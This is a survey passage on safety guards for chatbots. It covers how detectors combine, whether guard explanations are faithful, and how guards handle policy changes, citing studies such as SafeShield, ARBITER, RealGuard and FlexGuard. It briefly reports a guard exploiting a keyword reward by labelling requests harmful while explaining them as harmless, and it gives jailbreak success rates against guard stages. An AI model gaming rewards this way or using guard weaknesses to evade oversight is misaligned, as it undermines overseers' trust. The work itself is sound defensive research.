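The best test of a combining rule would keep every detector the same and change only how their outputs affect the decision. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) come close in *SAFESHIELD* with a safety system for small chatbots. SafeShield decides, in order, whether to admit a request, how to handle it, whether it has found documents that support an answer, and whether to release the reply. They tested it with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

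In one experiment with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, the input check still recorded its decision to reject a request, but the rejection no longer stopped the chatbot from answering. The system's interception rate for harmful requests fell from 81.5% to 54.0%, while refusals of harmless requests hardly changed (10.0% against 9.5%). A fall was inevitable because the experiment made the system ignore correct rejections, but the 54.0% measures how much the chatbot's own refusals and the later checks could recover.

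The other experiment is more informative. SafeShield checks whether retrieved documents support an answer before releasing it. Zhou and colleagues withheld the documents from this final check but left retrieval, answering and the check itself unchanged. Over 200 examples, this reduced the accuracy of the release decisions from 96.0% to 69.5%. Nearly all the new errors were false alarms, and the system blocked 34.0% of answers, up from 5.5%. The answers it released were about as faithful to the documents as before.

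Removing whole stages shows that the value of one check depends on the others. On 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, one attack succeeded with the input check in place, whether or not the output check was also there. Removing only the input check raised the success rate to 6.75%, and removing both raised it to 16.5%. A developer who tested only the removal of the output check would conclude that it was useless, although it stopped many attacks when the input check was absent.

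SafeShield also has a rule much like GLiGuard's refusal override. The input check immediately admits any request that matches a list of harmless patterns, even if the other two input signals would flag it. None of the ablations removes this rule. An error here does less harm than an error in GLiGuard's refusal label, because SafeShield still checks the reply before releasing it.

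## Whether the explanation a guard gives is the reason for its verdict

The explanation that comes with a wrong verdict can look right and still mislead a developer about what caused the error. This applies to the factor values from a factor-based guard, the reasoning from a reasoning guard, and the words that some guards quote from the request as evidence. A developer has to find the cause before repairing the verdict, and the explanation is the obvious place to look.

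A guard's explanation is plausible if a person who compares it with the text finds it sensible, and consistent if it supports the guard's verdict. It is faithful if the things it cites caused the verdict, so that changing them would change the verdict.

Suppose a guard flags the carer's question about medicines and gives the explanation that an answer could help someone poison a relative. This explanation is plausible and consistent, but it isn't faithful if the guard flags every request that contains the word "dangerous", including questions about dangerous dogs. A faithful explanation would cite that word. The word is a bad reason to flag a request, but the developer could use the explanation to fix the guard.

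A person can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, and consistency by comparing it with the verdict. To judge faithfulness, they have to change what the explanation cites, run the guard again and see whether the verdict changes.

### What a verdict rule guarantees

A verdict rule makes part of that experiment unnecessary. The rule's only inputs are the factor values, so they are the complete reason for the verdict, and a reader can work out by hand what verdict a different value would have produced.

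The rule also explains verdicts that have two sufficient reasons. When someone who means harm gets harmful instructions without a refusal, I = 1, S = 1 and R = 0. If only S changes, the exchange is still unsafe because the user means harm and the reply doesn't refuse. If only I changes, it is still unsafe because the reply gives harmful instructions. An experimenter who changed one factor at a time might therefore conclude that neither I nor S mattered, although the rule shows that both did.

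This guarantee covers only the step from factors to verdict. A neural network still computes the factors from the text. If the classifier for I outputs 1 because the request contains the word "dangerous", then I = 1 is the reason for the "unsafe" verdict, but the user's intent is not. To test the step from text to factors, a developer has to edit the text and check whether the factor changes.

### An intent score that carries the verdict

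Leakage can make a factor explanation misleading even when every factor value looks right. Suppose a guard's only factor is a score from 0 to 1 for the user's intent to harm. Its classifier reads the whole exchange, and the developer trained it on both intent labels and verdicts.

| Exchange | Cases | True intent | Correct verdict | Intent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning user, harmless reply | 600 | 0 | Safe | 0.1 |
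| Well-meaning user, reply gives harmful steps | 150 | 0 | Unsafe | 0.4 |
| User who means harm, reply complies | 250 | 1 | Unsafe | 0.9 |

A reviewer who reads any score above 0.5 as "means harm" will get the intent right in all 1,000 cases, and a rule that flags any score above 0.3 will get all 1,000 verdicts right. But true intent can't produce those verdicts, because it is 0 for both the 600 safe exchanges and the 150 unsafe ones. The safe exchanges score 0.1 and the unsafe ones 0.4 because the score also encodes what the reply does.

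The size of the leak is

leakage = H(verdict | true intent) − H(verdict | true intent and score)

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Before anyone knows the intent, the verdict has 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the true intent leaves 0.54 bits, and the score removes all of that, so the leakage is 0.54 bits. More than half of what the score tells the rule about the verdict is therefore information that the true intent doesn't contain.

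For the 150 exchanges in the middle row, the log shows "unsafe, intent 0.4", which suggests doubt about the user's intent. If a reviewer sees that the user is a carer and correctly lowers the score to 0, the verdict wrongly changes to "safe", although the reply still gives harmful steps.

#### Rounding the score

The simplest remedy is to give the rule a value of either 0 or 1. A developer could also put the value into words, such as "the user shows no intent to harm", and have a language model reach the verdict from those words without seeing the exchange. Both methods remove the difference between 0.1 and 0.4.

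Replacing the soft score with a hard value removes the accuracy that depended on the score's extra information. The rule now receives the same value for 600 safe exchanges and 150 unsafe ones, so it makes at least 150 errors. Adding S as a second factor would fix them. These errors reveal the need for that factor, which the soft score had hidden.

Rounding has another cost, because it discards the real doubt that *PL-Guard* keeps by passing probabilities to its rule.

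Rounding does not stop every leak, either. Training on verdicts might push the intent score above 0.5 for 100 of those 150 well-meaning users. Their scores would then round to 1, and the guard would get 100 verdicts right for a false reason. But a reviewer could find these wrong factor values by reading the exchanges.

#### Checking only a few cases

In the example above, the kind of check matters more than the number of cases. A reviewer who compares the rounded intent with the text will never find a fault, even after checking 1,000 exchanges, which reviewers rarely have time to do.

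A better check is to replace each soft score with the true value and apply the rule again. This changes the verdict in 150 of the 1,000 cases. Ten cases chosen at random would include at least one of these about 80% of the time, compared with about 99% for ten chosen from the 400 flagged cases.

### Reasoning written from the answer

Reasoning guards have no rule that ties the explanation to the verdict, so any link between the two has to come from training. For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a training set of 127,544 cases by giving GPT-4o each case with its correct labels and asking for the reasoning steps. They instructed it to keep the reasoning consistent with the conclusion. They then trained Llama models of three sizes to write such reasoning before the labels.

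In a second stage, the model answers each case several times. The researchers keep the cases with both right and wrong answers and train the model to prefer the right ones. An answer counts as right if its labels are correct, so an answer with bad reasoning and labels that are correct by luck can become the preferred example. The method also gives extra weight to cases the model usually gets wrong, where lucky answers are probably most common.

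The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner averaged an F1 of 81.09 on six benchmarks for requests, compared with 77.99 for WildGuard. The two guards differ in base model and training data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In a controlled comparison, Na found that reasoning had no measurable effect on Llama, and other evidence suggests that the verdict is usually settled before reasoning begins.

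In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the finished GuardReasoner models further, using either written reasoning or labels only. The versions trained with reasoning scored 0.54 points higher than the label-only versions at 1 billion parameters, 0.20 lower at 3 billion and 0.66 higher at 8 billion. All of these models had already learned from reasoning once, so the comparison can't show what that first training added. It does suggest that a guard gains little accuracy from writing out its reasoning for every case.

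#### A gain from critiques that come too late

Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *THINKGUARD*, report a clearer gain, from explanations that can't have influenced the verdict. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails with added critiques, which larger models wrote after seeing the correct labels. ThinkGuard writes its verdict first, then any violated categories, then the critique. Its training loss for one example is

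−log p(verdict | exchange) − log p(critique | exchange, verdict)

A control version learned from the labels alone. The table shows F1.

| Test set | Labels only | Labels and critiques |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| ToxicChat | 56.0 | 63.5 |

The critiques didn't help on BeaverTails, the source of the training data, but they helped a good deal on two of the other three sets. They may have taught the model to notice details that a one-word label doesn't indicate. The case for using factors only in training is similar, and Ferrao and colleagues' experiment with rewards for intent showed a similar pattern of gains on unfamiliar data.

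But a developer could delete every critique from ThinkGuard's output without changing any verdict, so the higher F1 is no evidence that the critiques are faithful. They might be faithful if they cite the details the verdict depended on, but testing this would require changing those details and running the guard again.

### Rewarding agreement with the verdict

In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained their guard, GuardAdvisor, to keep its explanations consistent with its labels. The guard labels each request harmful or harmless and adds a short explanation, but doesn't block the request. The software puts the label and explanation in front of the request before the chatbot answers, so an explanation that contradicted the label would give the chatbot conflicting advice.

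GuardAdvisor first learned to imitate explanations written by DeepSeek-R1 and then went through reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues found that a reward based on matching keywords was easy to exploit, because the guard could label a request harmful, explain why it was harmless and still score well.

They replaced that reward with a language model judge. An answer gets 1 if it contains exactly one label, the label is correct, and the explanation fits both the label and a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. The guard generates several answers to each request, and training favours those with above-average rewards.

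This reward measures consistency and, through the reference explanation, some plausibility, but not faithfulness. GuardAdvisor writes the label first, so the easiest way to earn the reward is to choose a label and then write a standard justification for it.

If the explanation had no effect on the label, that may be less of a problem for an advisor than for a reviewer's log. The chatbot reads the advisor's explanation, so the wording can still affect the reply.

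The reward didn't make GuardAdvisor unusually accurate. It correctly passed 95.08% of harmless requests and flagged 85.95% of harmful ones, for an average of 90.52%. WildGuard averaged 90.37%, catching more harmful requests but raising more false alarms.

### Deleting the words a guard cites

In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (July 2026) directly tested the faithfulness of ARBITER, their guard for checking requests. ARBITER writes the best case for calling the request safe, the best case for calling it unsafe, and a short comparison of the two. It then names the winning case and labels the request. If the label is "unsafe", it also quotes the exact words that make the request unsafe.

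The researchers took requests that ARBITER had correctly flagged, deleted the quoted phrases and ran the model again. Its average probability for "unsafe" was 0.99 on the original requests. The table shows the average after each deletion, for versions tested on the dataset they were trained on.

| Dataset | First phrase deleted | First three deleted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.542 | 0.217 | 0.192 |
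| ToxicChat | 0.642 | 0.471 | 0.428 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.877 | 0.627 | 0.561 |

The quoted words matter to the verdict, especially on AEGIS 2.0. On WildGuardMix, however, ARBITER still leaned towards "unsafe" on average without any of the phrases it had quoted. Many WildGuardMix requests are disguised jailbreaks, so the evidence may be spread over the whole text. The average could also combine cases where the verdict flipped completely with cases where it hardly moved.

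Islam and colleagues don't report what happens when they delete the same number of other words. Ranjbar and colleagues included that control in their deletion test. Without it, part of the drop could come simply from damaging the request. ARBITER could also do well on the deletion test by quoting most of the request.

The test covers only correct "unsafe" verdicts, though a reviewer needs explanations most for false alarms. Missed harms get no useful explanation, because ARBITER gives the same phrase, "safe prompt", for every "safe" verdict.

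The researchers also compared ARBITER's quotes with phrases marked in an annotated version of each dataset. F1 ranged from 66.7 to 78.1 when the training and test data came from the same source. This measures plausibility, or whether the guard cites the words an annotator would cite.

#### Whether ARBITER follows its own reasoning

The deletion test covers only the quotes. To check the written reasoning, two annotators each read 200 examples and judged whether it was consistent. The comparison supported the final label in about 85% of the examples. The named winner matched the label in 99.5%, so in most of the inconsistent examples the comparison did not support the named winner.

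The training data may explain this. ARBITER's base model wrote the reasoning without seeing the correct label, and the researchers then added the correct winner and label. A training example could therefore have a comparison that favoured "safe" just before the word "unsafe". An extra loss term pushes the model's internal representation of the comparison towards the correct side, but it doesn't change the text the model learns to write. Some of the 15% may also be comparisons that never reached a conclusion, because ARBITER has only 40 tokens for them.

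It is hard to tell whether the reasoning makes ARBITER more accurate. ARBITER beat a version trained without reasoning in eight of nine combinations of training and test data, by 1.5 points of F1 on average. But it also used a different training loss, which averages the error separately for the reasoning, the winner, the label, the quotes and the punctuation, so that the long reasoning doesn't outweigh the one-word label.

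With an ordinary loss, the same reasoning lowered F1 in eight of the nine combinations. The ablation doesn't include the new loss without reasoning, so it can't show whether ARBITER's reasoning improves accuracy or the new loss only keeps the reasoning from lowering it.

### Explanations produced on request

Writing out reasoning for every request is slow, so two later guards do it only when someone asks. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, October 2026) describes the first, LR-GUARD, which comes from the same group as ARBITER. It replaces ARBITER's written reasoning with 32 slots in the model's input, with eight for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the comparison. The model processes them all in a single pass. LR-GUARD takes 0.51 seconds for a single request, compared with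 9.82 for ARBITER.

LR-GUARD still quotes the words it treats as evidence. The researchers compared those quotes with the annotated phrases, which measures plausibility, but they didn't repeat the deletion test.

If a reviewer wants the reasoning, a second set of added weights turns the contents of the slots into text after the verdict, and the text never feeds back into the verdict. The researchers trained these weights to reproduce what ARBITER had written, so a good reconstruction shows what the older guard would probably have said. To measure similarity to ARBITER, one annotator read 100 examples and judged that all three pieces kept ARBITER's meaning in 72. The reconstructed comparison was consistent with LR-GUARD's own label in 85.

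#### Swapping the hidden reasoning

To test whether the slots influence the verdict, Islam and colleagues also replaced the activations at all 32 slots with those from another request of similar length, which LR-GUARD had classified correctly. When the other request had the opposite label, LR-GUARD generally became less confident in the right verdict, so the slots do affect the verdict.

When the two requests had the same label, replacing one request's slots with the other's made LR-GUARD more confident on average. If the slots held an argument about the specific request, the swap should have lowered its confidence.

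The verdict seems to depend mostly on whether the slots encode "safe" or "unsafe", much as the leaky intent score effectively contained the verdict. Some of the increase may come from requests that LR-GUARD had originally got wrong, since the swap would supply the right answer, but that would also mean the slots were passing on a label. The experiment is good evidence that the hidden states affect the verdict, but it doesn't test whether the reconstructed text describes what they contribute.

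#### RealGuard's audit decoder

RealGuard, from August 2026, also reasons through internal states, but it uses a separate 1-billion-parameter model, the audit decoder, to write explanations. The decoder receives the exchange and the guard's internal states. It was trained to produce shortened versions of GuardReasoner's training explanations, which GPT-4o wrote to fit the correct labels. Training the decoder doesn't change the guard.

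Liu and colleagues used a Qwen model to judge whether each explanation was acceptable, meaning broadly true to the exchange and specific enough to support a judgement. They also trained a decoder that never received the guard's internal states, and tested others that received only those states.

| What the decoder receives | Acceptable, 3-billion guard | Acceptable, 8-billion guard |
|---|---|---|
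| Exchange and internal states | 86.45% | 87.73% |
| Exchange only | 83.75% | 83.75% |
| Internal states only | 38.13% | 58.95% |

In the middle row, a decoder with no access to the guard produced acceptable explanations 83.75% of the time, only 3 to 4 points less often than the full version. Most of the score therefore reflects how well a small language model can discuss the exchange, regardless of what the guard did. The same concern applies to LR-GUARD, because its reconstruction can also draw on the request itself.

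Human reviewers agreed with the Qwen model about whether an explanation was acceptable in 94.8% of 386 cases, so the model seems to judge plausibility well. In a second test, the Qwen model inferred a label from each explanation, and the researchers compared that label with the correct one in the dataset. Neither test compared the explanation with the guard's own verdict, so neither measured whether the two were consistent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations don't prove that the stated reasons caused the verdict.

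They also show that an explanation can support a mistake. In one of their examples, a user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal, and the chatbot says it isn't. Digoxin is a heart medicine that can kill in overdose. RealGuard labelled the reply harmless, and the decoder's explanation was that the reply "provides factual information without any negative implications". A reviewer who didn't know the medicine would probably approve the verdict.

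## What happens when the policy changes or a verdict is wrong

A reviewer who knew that digoxin can kill would reject RealGuard's verdict, and the developer would then have to correct the guard. A policy change creates the same kind of work, because it makes some correct verdicts wrong. It also provides a useful robustness test, the reverse of the one behind the flip rate, because the text stays the same while the correct verdict changes. A guard fails this test if it keeps a verdict that the new policy makes wrong, or changes one that the new policy doesn't affect.

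Suppose the developer of the medicines chatbot decides that a warning about dangerous combinations is fine whoever reads it. The new rule keeps the condition S = 1 (the reply gives harmful steps) and drops the condition I = 1 and R = 0 (the user means harm and the reply contains no refusal). The verdict changes only when I = 1, S = 0 and R = 0, which is one of the eight combinations of factor values.

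| Design | What the developer changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factor-based guard | Deletes the second condition from the rule | The classifier for S still makes its old mistakes |
| Guard that reads a written policy | Rewrites a sentence in the prompt | The model may ignore the sentence or apply it too widely |
| End-to-end guard | Relabels the affected training examples and retrains | The developer may miss some examples, and other verdicts may shift |

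If the training data contains only verdicts, someone has to read every "unsafe" exchange to find the warnings that need relabelling. By contrast, an edit to a verdict rule can be as small as changing one of SafetyAnalyst's weights.

### Repairing the question that failed

*SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) represents a decision as a tree of questions. Each question has written criteria for answering "yes", "no" or "unknown", so the tree can distinguish a condition that the text fails from one that the text doesn't settle. A model called the judge reads the case and answers one question at a time, and each answer leads to another question or to the final decision. The answers are the factors, which the tree turns into a verdict.

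A person can write the tree, or software can fit it to labelled cases. To fit it, the judge first answers every question for every case. The software then starts the tree with the question that has the largest information gain:

gain = H(decision) − sum over answers of (share of cases with that answer × H(decision among those cases))

Suppose half of 100 exchanges are unsafe, so H, the uncertainty in bits, is 1. The judge answers "yes" to "Does the reply give harmful steps?" for 40 exchanges, all unsafe, "no" for 50, of which 5 are unsafe, and "unknown" for 10, of which 5 are unsafe. The remaining uncertainty is 0.4 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.33 bits, so the gain is 0.67 bits. The software repeats this within each group of cases until it reaches a size limit, then labels the end of each path with the most common correct decision among the cases that reach it.

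Koh and colleagues' sequential training is similar, because its rule also adapts to the mistakes of the model that supplies the factors. But the tree may not suit another judge. Gao and colleagues tested this on ShARC, a dataset where users ask whether a written rule applies to them.

| Method, all with the same judge | Accuracy on 8,276 cases |
|---|---|
| Judge gives the decision directly | 68.23% |
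| Tree fitted to a different judge | 47.87% |
| Tree fitted to this judge, from 12 questions | 64.39% |
| Same, after one round of new questions | 67.70% |

The trees in the second and third rows used different lists of questions, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap. But the two judges did answer differently. On one question, the older judge answered "no" in 96% of the fitting cases and never "unknown", while the newer one answered "no" in 35% and "unknown" in 24%.

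The finished tree was about as accurate as direct judgement but needed about three questions per case instead of one. In the last improvement, a language model read misclassified cases and wrote eight new questions. Refitting the tree then corrected 975 wrong decisions but made 701 right ones wrong. Refitting can change the verdict on any case, whereas correcting one answer by hand affects only that case.

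#### What the repairs achieved

Gao and colleagues made more targeted repairs on BANKING77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types. The first tree got 553 test cases wrong, and 542 of those had at least one wrong answer on the path. Reviewers checked 122 suspect answers from the training cases and confirmed that 83 were the judge's mistakes. Retraining the judge on those 83 and rewording 14 ambiguous questions raised accuracy from 84.83% to 86.16%. Before that, choosing a better threshold for turning the judge's scores into answers had raised accuracy from 82.04% to 84.83%, which was about two thirds of the total gain.

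The example closest to a guard's work is a Chinese advertising policy that bans claims that a product makes people taller, unless they concern children's development. The judge first answered one question about the whole clause and then separate questions about the claim and the exemption.

| Questions | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole clause | 18 | 24 | 0 |
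| One for the claim, one for the exemption | 15 | 5 | 3 |

F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.79, but the new question also caused three new misses. In one, the judge gave "yes" a probability of 0.51 when asked whether a listing for seaweed calcium concerned minors, although the listing mentions no child. A reviewer could find that answer, change it to "no" and get the right verdict. The test used only 65 listings from a development set, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

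They also trained a language model to edit trees by itself. In two test runs from the same starting tree, the model's edits raised accuracy on 349 ShARC development cases from 64.47% to 73.35% in one and 70.20% in the other.

A fitted tree loses some of the advantage factor-based guards have when the policy changes, because the decisions at the ends of its paths come from cases labelled under the old policy. The ShARC tree avoids this problem because the judge reads the relevant rule with each case, and the questions are general, such as whether the user's situation meets a required condition.

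### Turning provisions into code

Policies that already specify conditions and exceptions need less fitting. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) translates laws into programs and uses them to check real cases for violations. It deals with legal compliance rather than chatbot moderation, but it separates facts from rules in the same way.

GPT-5 turns each provision into three pieces of code. The first tests whether the provision applies, and the second tests whether the case complies with it. The third, called the effect, handles exceptions because it can change the status of another provision. In South Korea's privacy law, for example, Article 15(3) is an exception to the consent requirement in Article 15(1). A language model scores each draft for logic, syntax and similar qualities, and GPT-5 revises it for up to ten rounds.

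The code contains blanks for the facts. To fill in a blank, a smaller model splits it into questions about who acted, what they did, when and where. It answers each question True, False or None, where None means the record has too little information to answer. In one case, an agency sent facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 and disclosed this in October 2021. A model that judged the case directly found that the agency complied, because it had disclosed the arrangement. The code found a violation, because the law requires that people can look up the information at any time.

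The table shows F1 at identifying violated articles. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model read the cases for all the methods.

| Law | Direct prompting | Best other structured method | Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 46.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| GDPR | 43.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| South Korean privacy law | 29.4 | 43.0 | 55.3 |

Direct prompting had high recall but produced far too many false positives. On the EU AI Act, the reported recall and F1 imply a precision of about 30%, compared with 98% for the program. This comparison favors the program, because GPT-5 wrote its rules and the directly prompted Qwen model had no such help. Kim and colleagues also compared the method with GPT-5 itself on two other legal tasks, where the gain over this strong model was between one and four points. The program scored 92.0% against 90.7% on telemarketing rules, and 82.7% against 78.8% on tax law, where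 the smaller GPT-5 Mini reached 81.3%.

After an amendment, a developer could regenerate the code for one article, but Kim and colleagues don't test this, since they compare different laws rather than versions of the same law. They acknowledge their automatic checks don't establish that the code preserves the law's meaning, so a person would still have to read each change. Their treatment of missing facts also suits a court better than a guard. When the record leaves a condition unproven, the program doesn't find a violation. A guard with that default would pass a request whenever the user left out the incriminating detail.

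### Finding the facts and combining the rules

An explicit rule helps most if models can find the facts but can't combine them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities separately in *RuleSafe-VL*. They broke public moderation policies from platforms such as YouTube and Reddit into 93 conditions and 92 relations between them, such as one condition overriding another. They tested ten vision-language models on 2,166 cases. The scores below give equal weight to each possible answer, however rare it is. LLaVAGuard is a safety model, and Qwen2.5-VL is a general model of the same size.

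| Task | Best model | Human experts | LLaVAGuard | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which conditions does the case meet? | 69.3 | 91.2 | 55.9 | 47.0 |
| How do the conditions relate? | 64.8 | 86.7 | 4.7 | 25.6 |
| Is there enough evidence to decide? | 64.5 | 88.9 | 48.7 | 34.6 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that relating the conditions is the main bottleneck. This is clearly true of LLaVAGuard and the smaller open models, but less clearly true of the best models, which score 21.9 points below the human experts on both of the first two tasks.

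The relations depend only on the policy, so a developer can write all 92 by hand once and let software apply them. But the guard has to check the conditions for every new case, and no verdict rule can correct a wrong answer about them. A factor-based guard would therefore remove the relations as a source of error, but not the conditions.

Giving the models the explicit rules in their prompts hardly helped them decide whether the evidence was sufficient. The largest gain was 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 lost 3.8. But the models still had to apply the rules themselves, so this doesn't test what would happen if software applied them.

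The benchmark also includes a rough test of policy change. Lu and colleagues kept the image and text fixed but varied the audience (general or children) or the purpose (such as medical or educational), which can change the correct verdict. The best model got every version right in only 35.4% of cases, compared with 84.2% for the human experts.

### Guards that read the policy

Supporters of learned guards can reply that a guard doesn't need explicit factors to follow a new policy, because it can read the policy, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does.

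The cleanest evidence comes from *Safety Through Reasoning*, an NVIDIA study by Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025). They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WildGuardMix with and without written reasoning, then measured F1 under policies that weren't in the training data. These policies came from DynaGuardrail, which includes bans on financial and tax advice, and CoSA, which has policies that can contradict ordinary safety training, such as one that permits slurs in a game.

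| Guard | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.604 | 0.755 | 0.688 |
| Llama, no guard training | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.788 |
| Llama, labels only | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Llama, one sentence of reasoning | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.854 |
| Llama, full reasoning | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |

WildGuard did worst because its prompt has no place for a policy. Reasoning made almost no difference on DynaGuardrail but added 6.4 points on CoSA. That fits Na's expectation that reasoning helps when a policy is complicated. Full reasoning made the guard take 171% longer than the fastest version, while a single sentence of reasoning added only 35%. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a guard that can run with or without reasoning, so a developer could turn reasoning on only for an unfamiliar policy.

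Training as a guard can also make a model worse at following a policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gave models the rules of the social network Bluesky and tested them on real posts. Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 on randomly chosen posts, against 0.44 for the general model it was built on, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap. For general models, adding detailed enforcement rules to the prompt raised F1 by up to 25%. Showing a model past decisions instead of instructions worked about as well (0.59 against 0.60) but cost about three times as much to run. Only 27 of the 1,000 random posts were harmful, so small differences in these scores mean little.

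#### The same text under four sets of rules

The Bluesky test uses one policy throughout. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) instead judges the same 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, for news comments, esports chat, shopping reviews and a coding forum. Each set lists what it forbids and permits everything else. For example, the shopping rules ban all insults, while the esports rules ban insults about gender but allow general abuse.

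Six models given the rules averaged an F1 of 0.58 across the four sets, ranging from 0.54 to 0.61. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average to 0.61. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-v3.1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5 from 0.57 to 0.55. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Dong and colleagues excluded OpenAI's general gpt-oss models, which often refused to answer, and the results don't cover gpt-oss-safeguard, a separate model.

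They attribute many errors to safety training that overrides the written rules, citing GPT-4.1, whose precision was 0.72 on shopping reviews but 0.51 on esports chat. That explanation is plausible, but precision would have fallen anyway, because the same rate of false alarms produces lower precision when there are fewer real violations. At least 591 of the texts contain an insult that the shopping rules forbid, whereas the behaviours banned in esports chat occur fewer than 500 times.

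These rules would suit a factor-based guard well. Each ban combines one of five actions, such as an insult, with one of ten targets, such as gender. If a classifier identified the pairs in a text, software could look them up in the current list, and a policy change would require editing only the list. Dong and colleagues labelled the pairs but didn't test such a guard. It would probably do worst on rare pairs. In a related task, naming every kind of violation in a text, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 over all labels but only 0.54 when each kind counted equally.

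### Moving a threshold

Sometimes a developer wants the same policy, only stricter or looser. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that gives each text a harm category and a risk score from 0 to 100, and the developer chooses the score above which a text counts as unsafe. They tested the guard on 4,000 examples that human annotators sorted into five severity levels. A strict policy permits only the benign level, a moderate one also permits low severity, and a loose one permits the lowest three levels.

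The table shows F1 on requests. The first row follows from the benchmark's composition. Ding and colleagues chose thresholds for WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and the tuned version of FlexGuard on separate validation data, and gave GPT-5 written instructions for each policy.

| Guard | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
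| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| FlexGuard, preset thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

Ding and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3Guard's F1 score drops by 19.2% in relative terms, or 16 points, from the strict to the loose policy. Much of that drop may come from the benchmark, because half of the examples are unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter are under the loose one. For a guard with a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 20% under both policies, that difference alone would lower F1 from 83 to 69.

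FlexGuard still has a large advantage under the loose policy, and all the guards were tested on the same examples. Moving the threshold of a guard that learned only two labels may not help. On replies, WildGuard scored 66.67 under the strict policy and 54.55 under the moderate one, exactly what it would get by flagging everything, so the search for a better threshold apparently found none.

The severity labels seem to make the difference. A version trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels averaged 64.3 on requests. Replacing those labels with random scores in the matching range gave 64.6, but using severity scores from a language model that followed a written rubric gave 77.9. Further training raised the average to 81.8. FlexGuard is therefore arguably a factor-based guard with one factor, severity, and a very short rule.

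One threshold can't handle every difference between platforms. Ding and colleagues observe that X allows labelled adult content while some Reddit communities restrict it. Raising FlexGuard's threshold to allow that content would also let through more violence. FlexGuard outputs a category, so a developer could set a separate threshold for each category, though the experiments use a single threshold for all of them.

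### When editing the rule isn't enough

Suppose the medicines chatbot opens to hospital pharmacists, and the new policy lets them see which doses are lethal. Two exchanges can now have the same values of I, S and R but need different verdicts because only one user is a pharmacist. No edit to the rule can fix this, because the factors aren't sufficient under the new policy, even if they were under the old one.

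Before editing anything, a developer can check whether the new policy needs a factor that the guard model lacks. Reviewers label a sample of past cases under the new policy, and software groups the cases by their factor values. If reviewers give different verdicts to cases in the same group, a factor is missing.

| Change of policy | Is a rule edit enough? |
|---|---|
| Allow warnings whoever reads them | Yes, the rule drops a condition |
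| Allow general insults but not insults about gender | Yes, if the guard records the action and its target |
| Allow adult content but stay strict on violence | Yes, if the guard records severity and category |
| Exempt height claims about children | Only after someone adds a question about children |
| Show lethal doses to pharmacists | Only after someone adds a factor for the user's job |

As with the carer and the poisoner, no design can handle the last change if nothing in the text shows who the user is. The developer has to supply that information from another source, such as the hospital's staff accounts.

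When the text does contain the evidence, developers no longer have to collect thousands of labels to add a factor. A model such as SemTree's judge can answer a newly written question immediately, although the three missed height claims show why someone should check its answers first. But developers can't tell from the guard's log alone that a question is missing, because the log records the same factor values for the pharmacist as for everyone else.
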